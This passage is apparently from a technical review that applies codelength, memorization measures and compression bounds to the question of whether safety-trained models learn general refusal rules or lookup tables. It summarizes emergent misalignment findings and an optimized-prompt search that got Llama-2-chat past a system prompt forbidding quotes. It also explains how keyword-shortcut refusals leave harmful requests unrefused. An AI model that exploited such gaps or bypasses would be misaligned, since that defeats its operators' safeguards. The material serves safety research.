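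Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared two strategies that are closer to a lookup table and a rule. In one of their settings, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and a transformer predicts the next ball. It can either memorize the contents of all *D* urns and infer which one the balls come from, or estimate the contents from the balls drawn so far, which also works for urns that weren't in the training data. Memorizing predicts the training sequences better, but it requires a table that grows with *D*.

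Their formula weighs these two considerations:

log odds of memorizing = γ N^(1−α) × (L(general) − L(memorizing)) − log 2 × (K(memorizing)^β − K(general)^β).

Here *N* is the amount of training, *L* is a strategy's average loss on the training sequences, and *K* is the strategy's complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry it out. They fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of some networks. The formula then closely predicted the outputs of others, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting.

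More urns make the table longer, which favours the general strategy. Longer training favours memorizing, because its loss advantage keeps accumulating while the table's length stays the same. Some networks therefore learned the general strategy first and lost it later. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula represents as a weaker penalty on complexity. If safety training works similarly, a more varied set of harmful requests would make a model less likely to learn a lookup table, and many more passes over the same set would make it more likely. This extrapolates considerably from networks with only two possible strategies.

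### Extractability and counterexamples

Nobody can write a complete grammar for a concept like "harmful", but Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) avoided this difficulty in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by comparing features. A target feature always determines the correct label, while a spurious feature usually occurs with the target feature in training but doesn't reliably predict the label. They predicted that how much a fine-tuned model relies on the spurious feature would depend on how extractable each feature was before fine-tuning and on how many training examples contradicted the spurious one.

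For refusals, the design has four groups of prompts:

| | Contains a listed word | Contains no listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | In training | Never in training |
| Harmless | Counterexamples, from 0% to 50% of training | In training |

The rule "refuse if the prompt contains a listed word" is as accurate as the rule "refuse if the prompt is harmful" when there are no counterexamples. Each harmless prompt that contains a listed word is evidence against the word rule.

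Lovering and colleagues first trained small LSTMs on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. They measured extractability by the online codelength of a classifier that learns to detect the feature. Detecting a 2 took about 0.4 kilobits. One target feature, the presence of a 1, took 0.29, and with this target the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. Another target was that the first number equals the last, which took 398 kilobits. The network then kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. (A plain list of the 200,000 labels would take 200 kilobits, so the 398 also includes the cost of overconfident predictions on the early blocks.)

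They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with 20 pairs of target and spurious features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, since it has the singular noun but is ungrammatical. For each pair, the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model classified nearly every test sentence correctly. They compared this share with relative extractability, the codelength of the spurious feature divided by that of the target:

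| Model | Rank correlation between relative extractability and counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The negative sign means that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract. If the target was much easier to extract than the spurious feature, models used it even without counterexamples. The ratio of the two codelengths was usually a better predictor than either codelength alone, so a short code for harmfulness is not enough to conclude that a model will use harmfulness if the code for a keyword is much shorter.

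The correlations may overstate how well a measurement made beforehand predicts the result of fine-tuning. In the grammar experiments, the researchers measured the target's codelength by training the model to separate counterexamples from sentences that had both features, which is also what the model has to learn from the counterexamples during fine-tuning. They also let all the model's weights change, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model fixed. They say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature, and suggest testing this by training a model to make a feature more extractable before fine-tuning the model.

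They also found that a model might not use a target feature when an easier feature was available, even though all four pretrained models in the table could learn every target feature on its own.

### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed labels to encode, but researchers can measure the codelengths of the competing features before training starts. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had the target feature, and a negative one if it did not. A second model scored how positive the text was.

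For three pairs in which the spurious feature was easier to extract, the model needed these shares of counterexamples before it earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Code for target | Code for spurious feature | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" and not "movie" | Prompt starts with "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
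| Even number of spaces near the start | Prompt starts with a dash | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The order matches Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, and targets that were easier to extract than their rivals needed no counterexamples. However, three pairs give only a rough idea of the relationship, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature.

Their results for prompts with only the target feature, which in the refusal example are harmful prompts that contain no listed word, are more worrying for safety. Adding counterexamples raised the reward on such prompts for the rating task, but results for the other tasks were mixed. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt it trained on. A developer who adds harmless prompts about killing processes may therefore stop the needless refusals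 but still have a model that complies with harmful requests containing none of the listed words. Lovering and colleagues could not check this in their grammar experiments because sentences with only the target feature were hard to generate.

Too many counterexamples can also do harm. In the number-of-spaces task, when counterexamples were common, the reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features, apparently because the model had settled on negative continuations for every prompt. For a safety-trained model, the equivalent would be complying with everything because most prompts containing a listed word were harmless.

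These experiments used models from 2018 and 2019. The closest evidence from more recent models concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Both a narrow rule (give bad advice in that area) and a general rule (behave badly in general) fit this training data. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn the narrow rule, but the general one is more efficient and more stable. A companion post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, defines efficiency as lower training loss, even after accounting for the size of the learned change, and stability as robustness when that change is perturbed.

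In slides on this work, Soligo (2025) reports that mixing in good advice from other areas did not produce the narrow rule. The researchers got the narrow rule by penalizing changes to the model's behaviour in other areas. When they continued training without the penalty, the model reverted to the general rule. These measurements support the broad idea that some rules are easier for a pretrained model to learn, but because none of them is in bits, they do not test whether codelength predicts which ones.

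### The range of dataset sizes that favours the intended rule

Marty and colleagues add the amount of data to the comparison. The expected codelength of *N* training labels under a given rule is

total = cost of the rule + N × (unavoidable loss + excess loss).

The losses are averages per label, and the excess loss is what the rule adds to the loss of the best possible predictor. The unavoidable loss is the same for every rule, so it drops out of the comparison. On a graph of total against *N*, each rule is a straight line that starts at the cost of the rule and rises with its excess loss. A rule that costs more but predicts better overtakes a cheaper one when

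N = (difference in cost) / (difference in excess loss).

If the intended rule competes with a simpler shortcut and a more complex cue that predicts the training labels better, the intended rule has the shortest code only between two dataset sizes. In the earlier refusal example, its code becomes shorter than the four-word shortcut's at about 430 labels.

Now suppose that harmful and harmless prompts came from different websites, and that 100 phrases, at 10 bits each, identify the website well enough to predict the label with 0.5% errors. This cue takes 1,000 bits to describe, plus 0.045 bits per label. The intended rule takes 120 bits, plus 0.141 per label, so the cue has the shorter total codelength above 880/0.096, or about 9,200 labels. A developer who chooses the shortest code would therefore get the keyword shortcut with 300 prompts, the intended rule with 3,000, and the website cue,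 which will fail on prompts from anywhere else, with 30,000. If the cue took only 150 bits to describe, its code would become shorter than the intended rule's at about 310 labels, before the intended rule's became shorter than the shortcut's. The intended rule would then never have the shortest code, however much of this data the developer had.

Marty and colleagues used the coloured digits to test the two crossings separately. The images came from two groups. In one, digits of five or more were red and smaller digits were green, and in the other the colours were reversed. For the shortcut test, three quarters of the images came from one group, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Shape predicted it perfectly but took longer to learn.

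In the other test, the groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless for predicting the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. A small watermark at the edge of each image identified its group. A network that recognized the watermarks could use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones, but it had to memorize 100 watermark patterns to do so.

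The researchers estimated the codelength of each rule by shuffling all features except one across the training images, training networks on the result, and taking the area between the learning curve and its final level. They then trained other networks on the unshuffled data and tested which feature these relied on by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. The codelength estimates came from different training runs than the behaviour they were meant to predict, which avoids the circularity of the two-extension method.

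The switching points moved as the formula predicts. Adding noise to the colours made networks switch from colour to shape with less data. Adding noise to the link between shape and label made them switch from shape to watermarks sooner, and adding more watermark patterns delayed that switch.

Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can protect a model from learning complex, unreliable cues. This is correct within their theory but hard to apply, because a developer would need to know how many bits it takes to describe a cue that perhaps nobody has noticed. Changing the data is safer. If harmful and harmless prompts come from the same websites, the website no longer predicts the label better than the intended rule does, so a rule based on it never reaches a shorter total codelength. More varied data can also make the shortcut fail more often, so that the intended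 rule overtakes it after fewer examples.

They suggest that pretraining shortens the codelength of complex rules, since the model already contains some of the necessary structure. This would let a safety-trained model learn the intended rule from fewer examples. For the same reason, pretraining may shorten the codelength of a rule that recognizes a website's style, so the second crossing could come earlier too.

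In both tests, the unreliable feature had the shorter code at some dataset sizes because it compressed the training labels better, so a more accurate estimate of codelength would not have changed the result.

### Rules missing from the comparison

The two-extension method ranks only the rules that someone has written down, so it can mislead when the list is short. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment on tripling is an example. They trained networks on a single example that mapped 10 *a*'s to 30 *b*'s. Given a new input of *m* letters, a network might output 3*m* letters (tripling) or 30 again (repeating). For the LSTM without attention, tripling had a codelength of 22.26 nats and repeating had 53.81, so a comparison of only these two rules would have favored tripling. But the network did not triple perfectly in any run. In 92% of the runs, it output 2*m* + 10 letters, a rule that also fits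 the training example. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had included this rule among their candidates, and its codelength was 0.65 nats.

The developer could have taken the 22.26 nats as a warning, because a network that follows a rule consistently should encode its extension in very few nats. There is no such warning when the missing rule agrees with a listed one on all the new inputs. Suppose the 50 harmful prompts without a listed word are all rude and the 50 harmless prompts with one are all polite. A model that refuses rude requests will then encode the intended rule's labels in very few nats. Before relying on the result, the developer would have to vary rudeness too, and any other cue that might separate the two groups.

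Averaging over seeds can also hide differences in which algorithm each network learned. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. All the networks reached perfect accuracy at the training length, but they had learned two different algorithms. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks sorted as well as before and others failed almost completely.

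The networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists, while those that needed only one could not. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used one layer did better on longer inputs. The simpler algorithm was therefore more general in only one of the two tasks.

If half the retrained networks follow one algorithm and half follow the other, their average codelength on longer lists describes neither group. The developer should report the spread across seeds and also run the single-block test on the released model.

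## Measuring memorization one example at a time

Online codelength, regret and EDL each give one figure for a whole training set. A model may have learned the intended rule for most of its prompts and memorized the answers to a few odd ones, but a developer can't tell from a single figure which ones it memorized. To find them, the developer can compare each example's codelength under the trained model with its codelength under a reference model that learned the same general pattern but never saw that example. The number of bits by which the codelength is shorter under the trained model is the amount that model memorized about the example.

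The reference model is necessary because a predictable example takes few bits even if the trained model hasn't memorized it. Suppose a trained model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions with probability 0.99, so the label "refuse" takes 0.01 bits. A reference model that never saw the request refuses it with probability 0.95, so the label takes 0.07 bits. The trained model has therefore memorized at most 0.06 bits. Now suppose a labeler marked a harmless question about baking as "refuse" by mistake. The reference model gives this label a probability of 0.02, or 5.64 bits, and the trained model gives it 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The saving of 5.49 bits can only come from the example itself, since the general pattern is to answer harmless questions.

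### Unintended memorization

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), turned this comparison into a measure of a model's total memory. (A 2025 version had the title *How much do language models memorize?*) They divide what a model knows into generalization, which is information about the process that produces the data, and unintended memorization, which is information about one particular dataset. The memorized bits of an example *x* are

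m(x) = max(0, cost of x under the reference − cost of x under the trained model).

The floor of zero reflects a sender who has both models and uses whichever gives the shorter code.

Nobody knows the true process that generates ordinary text, so another model has to serve as the reference. The test counts general knowledge of the language as memorization if the reference is too weak, and misses real memorization if the reference trained on a near copy of the example.

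Random strings avoid both problems. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same method to strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore takes exactly 11 bits to encode, and each string takes 704. No string helps to predict another, so every bit saved must come from memory. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights on top of a frozen model. One adapter with 197,000 weights stored 620,000 bits when the strings contained 1.4 million bits in total, the same amount at 2.9 million, and 653,000 at 5.8 million. The level at which storage stops growing is the capacity, which Morris and colleagues put at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

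Models trained on larger and larger datasets memorized until their capacity was full. With even larger datasets, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize, plausibly because a model that can't store every text saves more bits by storing a regularity that many texts share.

### How firm the capacity figure is

Later estimates vary about fivefold:

| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
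|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on a small model | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 on larger datasets |
| Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.785 |

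Some of the variation comes from training time. Tan and colleagues' fully trained model held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Placement also matters, since adapters in the network's feed-forward layers stored about 50% more than adapters of equal size in its attention layers.

Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to model size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest network that could learn them all. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they attribute earlier, less favourable results to short training and limited tuning. But each new entity in their data also added a row to the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every word. With the largest dataset, that table made up 99% of the parameters.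 The facts carried about 700,000 bits, so the other 4,617 parameters would have needed to hold about 150 bits each to store them alone. A parameter is usually stored in only 16 or 32 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. When all parameters are counted, capacity per parameter was close to constant on the larger datasets, so their result changes little about how much a whole model can be expected to store.

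In some of the datasets, the facts followed a pattern, such as the sibling relation holding in both directions. Well-tuned networks used the pattern and needed less width than they did for random facts. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the patterned facts needed as much width as the random ones. Training settings can therefore determine whether a network uses a pattern or stores each fact separately.

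A model's capacity is too large to rule out a lookup table of refusals. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 1,000 one-bit labels would fit into about 280 parameters. Tan and colleagues estimate that an adapter of a common size for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits.

Spare capacity does not force a model to memorize. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, which follows a compact rule. They compared how long each model size took to generalize with how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random labels. Small models with more than enough capacity to store a lookup table still generalized as soon as they fitted the training set. Larger models memorized faster, and beyond a certain size they fitted the training set well before they generalized. (Song and Ye call this delay grokking, whereas Morris and colleagues use the word for the onset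 of generalization once capacity is full.) The model size at which the generalization and memorization times were equal correlated with the size at which the delay appeared, though with a consistent offset. A large language model would presumably memorize 1,000 refusal labels very quickly, but pretraining may also let it find the rule quickly. Small networks trained from scratch are a poor guide to which would happen first.

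### The adversarial compression ratio

A different test needs neither a reference model nor the model's probabilities. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, imagine a sender and receiver who share a language model. To send a string, the sender may transmit a prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest such prompt has fewer tokens than the string, the string counts as memorized. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

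ACR = tokens in the string / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly.

The line "To be or not to be, that is the question" has 12 tokens with its full stop, and the researchers found a four-token prompt that produces it, "urgesTOBE quote!". Its ratio is 12/4 = 3, so it counts as memorized. For a 26-token sentence that begins "The power of light struck him", the shortest prompt they found had 45 tokens. The ratio is 26/45, or 0.58, so sending the sentence itself would take fewer tokens than sending the prompt.

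The search starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target string more probable, with the model's gradients suggesting the swaps. After a success it tries a prompt one token shorter, and after a failure one five tokens longer. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it on Pythia-1.4B, a model with public training data:

| Text | Average ratio | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|
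| Famous quotes | 1.17 | 48% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| News published after training | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

The test can find text that a model withholds. Llama-2-7B-chat, given a system prompt not to output famous quotes, apologized when asked for one, but a few optimized tokens still made it output the quote.

A low ratio does not prove that a string was not memorized, because a better search might find a prompt short enough to change the result to "memorized". Like other practical codelengths, the length of the shortest prompt found is only an upper bound. Replacing the gradient-guided search with random swaps gave slightly longer prompts but the same order among the four kinds of text. This supports comparisons between kinds of text more than it supports the result for any single string near the threshold.

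Counting tokens is also a crude substitute for counting bits. The optimized prompts are gibberish, so no language model can compress them much. With a vocabulary of 50,000, four arbitrary tokens take 62 bits. If a reference model that wasn't trained on *Hamlet* needed 5 bits for each of the quotation's 12 tokens, it would encode the quotation in 60 bits, so the prompt would save nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for a stricter threshold, such as the compression another language model achieves without training on the text, but they used a ratio of 1 in their experiments.

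The most serious difficulty in separating rules from lookups is that a short prompt can trigger a rule. A capable model can respond to "Count from 1 to 1000" with thousands of tokens without having stored the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues put such prompts in a grey area outside their concern, which is copyright. Templates raise the same doubt. One of the Wikipedia sentences that Pythia had "memorized" describes the Burton as a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. A model that knows the template needs little more than the name and the city to produce it.

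### Training again without the example

Leave-one-out memorization supplies the ideal reference by repeating the training without the example in question. A version from 2023, which its inventors call counterfactual memorization, averages over many training sets:

memorization of x = average score on x after training with x − average score on x after training without x.

If the score is the negative of the code length in bits, this is the basic comparison with a reference model that had the same architecture, the same training and almost the same data. By this measure, the refusal memorizer from the earlier example memorized 1 bit per label and the rule learner about 0.02. Summed over all labels, these amounts roughly equal the difference between regret and EDL.

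The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Retraining once per prompt takes 1,000 runs for 1,000 prompts, before any repeats with other random seeds. Training on random halves of the prompts takes fewer runs. With 40 runs, each prompt appears in about 20 training sets and is missing from about 20, although the result then describes training on 500 prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even this kind of test impractical for legal disputes over large models, but it may be practical for fine-tuning a small adapter.

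Near-duplicates can make leave-one-out memorization misleadingly low, so the developer has to remove all wordings of a request together.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by using one reference model for many examples. The researchers trained pairs of language models on the same corpus, but inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of one model in each pair and used the other as the reference. The core set has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. Because the researchers chose the insertions at random, a difference between the paired models on an inserted text is good evidence of memorization. They found that models memorized the insertions less when the corpus was larger, and retained text less well if it came early in training. This design works when the insertions are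 unrelated. If they shared a rule, the reference would lack the rule as well as the examples, so the test would count learning the rule as memorization.

### Calibrating the measures

The measures can disagree, so it helps to try them on models in which the researcher has set the amount of memorization. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained families of models that differ only in how strongly training rewards confidence on the training text. Their loss is

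(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × loss after sharpening the predictions,

where sharpening divides the network's raw scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. For each of five benchmarks they inserted 50 questions with answers into the training data and held out 950. As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the inserted questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed.

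A sound measure of memorization should therefore rise with α on the inserted questions and stay flat on the others. This would check only the direction of the change, because the model already memorizes something in ordinary training (α = 0) and nobody knows how many bits each setting adds. The sharpened loss also acts directly on confidence, so a measure based on probabilities could change even if what the model stores does not.

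A random secret planted in the training data contains a known number of bits, so it can be used to check a measure of memorization. Tan and colleagues put random two-digit codes, worth 6.6 bits each, into fine-tuning data for a small language model. After supervised training, the model had stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a code that appeared four times. Eight-digit codes, worth 26.4 bits each, needed more repetition. The model stored 4.5 bits after one appearance and 23.8 after sixteen. A developer could run the same check on refusals by training a test copy of the model on some prompts whose labels were chosen by coin flip. Each label contains one bit, and no rule can predict it, so a working measure should give close to 1 bit per label if the model memorized them and close to 0 for coin-flip labels it never saw.

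### Trained prompts against matched prompts

Tests for verbatim text are nearly useless for refusals, because a refusal label carries about one bit of information and the wording of refusals is formulaic. Suppose the trained answer is a ten-token apology. A safety-trained model may give the same apology to a three-token harmful request, whether or not that request was in its training data. The ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens is then above 3, which shows that the model can produce the phrase but not what determines when it does.

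The developer should therefore measure whether the model refuses, regardless of how the refusal is worded. The refusal loss of a harmful prompt is −log₂ of the probability that the model refuses it, which the developer can estimate by sampling many answers and classifying each as a refusal or not. The test compares this loss on trained prompts with the loss on fresh prompts that match them in meaning and difficulty. The two losses should be nearly equal if the model follows a general rule, but the loss on fresh prompts will be much higher if it uses a lookup.

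Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, apply a similar idea to eight models that write code. They define memorization advantage as a model's probability of giving the right output for a training input minus its probability of doing so for a similar unseen input. To estimate this, they altered benchmark questions by small, increasing amounts and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They warn that a large drop may mean the model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered version, rather than that it memorized the original. A small drop is also ambiguous, because performance can't fall much if the model already fails on the original question.

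Matching for difficulty deals with the missing knowledge, and Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how to check the match. They fine-tuned a model on 2,000 additions and measured how many more bits it saved on those answers than on the answers to 2,000 held-out additions. To see whether one set happened to be easier, they trained control models on other additions and calculated the same difference. With supervised training, the difference was 215 bits for the model and 22 bits for its controls. This leaves about 193 bits specific to the training examples, or about 0.1 bits per example.

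For refusals, the controls would be copies of the original model that received the same safety training with different prompts. The original model itself is a poor reference because it lacks the general rule as well as the memorized answers. The calculation is

memorized bits per prompt = (fresh loss − trained loss) in the tested model − (fresh loss − trained loss) in the control,

where "trained" means the prompts on which the tested model trained. Suppose the losses are these:

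| Model | Trained prompts, bits | Fresh prompts, bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Control | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The model memorized about 0.32 bits per prompt. Without the control, the developer would have estimated 0.37 bits, because the trained prompts were 0.05 bits easier.

The safest way to match prompts is to write them in pairs before training and randomly choose one of each pair for the training set. Any remaining difference in difficulty is then due to chance. If an auditor has to write the matches after training, differences in style or source between the sets can create a gap unrelated to memorization.

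The developer should test with both light rewordings and new requests of the same kind. A lookup that depends on exact wording fails on light rewordings, but one that recognizes rewordings fails only on the new requests.

Single prompts are too noisy to support a conclusion. If the difference within a pair varies with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.1 bits, as large as the whole effect in the arithmetic experiment. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar noise in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* when they used a text's compressibility to predict how closely a model would reproduce it. The correlation was about 0.6 for individual texts. It rose above 0.9 when they pooled all texts that the model reproduced equally well and measured the variety of their tokens. Pooling removes noise of every kind, so the higher correlation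 supports comparing sets of prompts but does not make the prediction for any one text more reliable.

A small gap is evidence against memorization, but it doesn't show that the model learned the intended rule. A model that refuses every prompt has no gap, so the developer also needs to measure the loss on complying with matched harmless prompts. A model that relies on a keyword shortcut can also pass this test, as it can pass any test that uses examples from the same source.

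Unlike online codelength, the comparison also works after reinforcement learning, because it uses only finished models and prompts. In the arithmetic experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter with GRPO, a method that samples several answers and reinforces the ones that earn a reward. At similar accuracy, it stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 for supervised training. It stored none of the planted codes, because the model rarely guessed one and so rarely earned a reward for one. Refusals are more like the additions than the codes, because a chat model already refuses often, which gives reinforcement learning many chances to teach it to refuse particular prompts.

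## Compressing the weights

Comparing a model's answers to trained and matched prompts detects memorization. A developer can also look for it in the weights by finding the fewest bits that can describe them. The full list of weights for the CIFAR-10 network took far more bits than its labels, but most of those bits record the network's random starting point and the noise of training. They have no effect on what the network does, so a good description leaves them out.

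### Four ways to shorten a network

Pruning sets some weights to zero, so the sender transmits only the positions and values of the rest. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 table becomes a 1,000 by 4 table times a 4 by 1,000 table, which reduces the number of entries from a million to 8,000.

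Training in a random subspace restricts the network from the start. The sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate, say, 100 random directions in which the weights can move. Training adjusts only the distance along each direction, and the sender transmits those 100 distances.

For a table of a million weights, the sizes are roughly these:

| Description | Numbers sent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
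| Every weight, 32 bits each | 1,000,000 | 32,000,000 |
| Every weight, rounded to 4 bits | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Largest 1% of weights, 4 bits each | 10,000 | 121,000 |
| Two thin tables, 4 bits per entry | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 random directions, 4 bits each | 100 | 400 |

Two thirds of the bits for the pruned table encode the positions of the surviving weights. Using short codewords for common values can save more. If 90% of the entries in the thin tables round to zero and the rest are spread evenly over fifteen other values, each entry takes about 0.86 bits on average, and the total falls to about 6,900 bits.

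A bit count means little without the compressed network's loss, because a useless network can take as little as one bit to describe. Researchers therefore set a tolerance for how much the loss may rise and compress the network as far as that allows. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) search over combinations of rank and rounding, compress each result with the ordinary file compressor bzip2, and keep the smallest file whose loss stays within the tolerance.

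The right tolerance depends on the task. DeMoss and colleagues mostly allowed 1 nat on problems with 113 possible answers, where a uniform guess has a loss of 4.7 nats. A uniform guess between "refuse" and "comply" has a loss of only 0.69 nats, so a network that had lost the behaviour altogether could still pass with the same tolerance.

### Compressing the update instead of the model

A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 billion bits even at 2 bits per weight, and nearly all of those bits encode what it learned in pretraining. If safety training had made it memorize 10,000 refusal labels, those labels would account for less than a millionth of the total, and no measurement of the whole model would reveal them.

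The developer should therefore compress the weight update, which is the difference between the weights before and after safety training. The sender and receiver both have the original model, just as they shared a vocabulary in the refusal example, so the sender only needs to send the update. The developer then adds the compressed update to the original weights and checks that the model still refuses.

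The count covers only what safety training added. If the pretraining data contained the same prompts with their answers, the original model may have already memorized them, and a short update could be enough to bring them out.

### The Occam bound

For a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the model's decision to refuse was right, a short description gives a guarantee about new cases, known as an Occam bound:

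test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)).

Here *b* is the number of bits in the description, *n* the number of independent training examples, and *d* the probability that the guarantee fails. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a short proof, which runs as follows:

1. Take a single model, chosen before anyone collects the data. Its training error is an average over *n* independent cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than *t* is at most e^(−2nt²).
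2. In practice the developer chooses the model after seeing the data, and among many candidates some will fit well by luck. The proof therefore has to cover every model that the code can describe. It allows a model with a *b*-bit description a failure probability of d × 2^(−b).
3. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^(−b) add up to at most 1. The probability that any model at all exceeds its margin is therefore at most *d*.
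4. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to d × 2^(−b) and solving for *t* gives the square root in the bound.

As before, the developer has to fix the code before seeing the data. Specifying settings chosen afterwards takes extra bits. Lotfi and colleagues searched a grid of 576 combinations of settings, and naming one of them takes a little over 9 bits.

With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the bound adds these amounts to the training error:

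| Description | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 200 bits | 0.08 |
| 2,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 10,000 bits (a lookup) | 0.59 |

Guessing a yes-or-no label gives an error of 0.5, so the bound for the lookup is useless. More data would not help, because the lookup grows by one bit per label and the added term never drops below √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59. A rule has a fixed length, so its term shrinks towards zero as examples are added. If the model makes no training errors, a similar proof bounds the error by (b ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n, which is 0.014 for 200 bits and 0.14 for 2,000.

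The examples must be independent. If the 10,000 prompts are 2,500 requests, each worded four ways, then *n* is 2,500, and a 200-bit description adds 0.17 instead of 0.08.

The theorem holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that assigns its shortest codewords to bizarre rules. Its guarantee comes from the small number of models that can have short descriptions, whether or not those models are simple in any ordinary sense. So it does not connect the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that does.

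The bound also applies only to new cases from the same source as the training data. Suppose the developer collects 10,000 prompts by searching for four listed words, so that the keyword shortcut and the intended rule each err on 2% of them. The bound limits test error to 5.9% for the shortcut, which takes 40 bits, and to 8.6% for the intended rule, which takes 120. Both limits are correct for further prompts from the same search, and the shortcut's is lower.

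A developer who only wants an upper bound on the test error can get one with less work by using held-out prompts. With 1,000 of them, the formula applies with *b* = 0, and the bound is the error measured on those prompts plus 0.04.

### How tight the bounds are for language models

For large networks, such bounds were long vacuous, meaning no lower than the error of random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous ones for pretrained language models. They trained a 124-million-weight network with GPT-2's design on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but confined the training to a random subspace of low-rank factors. They then rounded the trained parameters to a few values and encoded those by frequency.

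The loss on a single token has no upper limit, and the proof needs one. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small uniform probability for every token, which caps the cost of the worst surprise. The bounds concern the average error per token on new documents from the same source:

| Measure | Bound, compressed training | Bound, ordinary training | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first choice of next token | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
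| Next token not among the top 100 choices | 58.34% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |

The compression that made the guarantee possible also made the model much worse. The compressed network used 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary one, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. A model can therefore predict text far better and still have a much worse bound, because nobody has found a short description of it.

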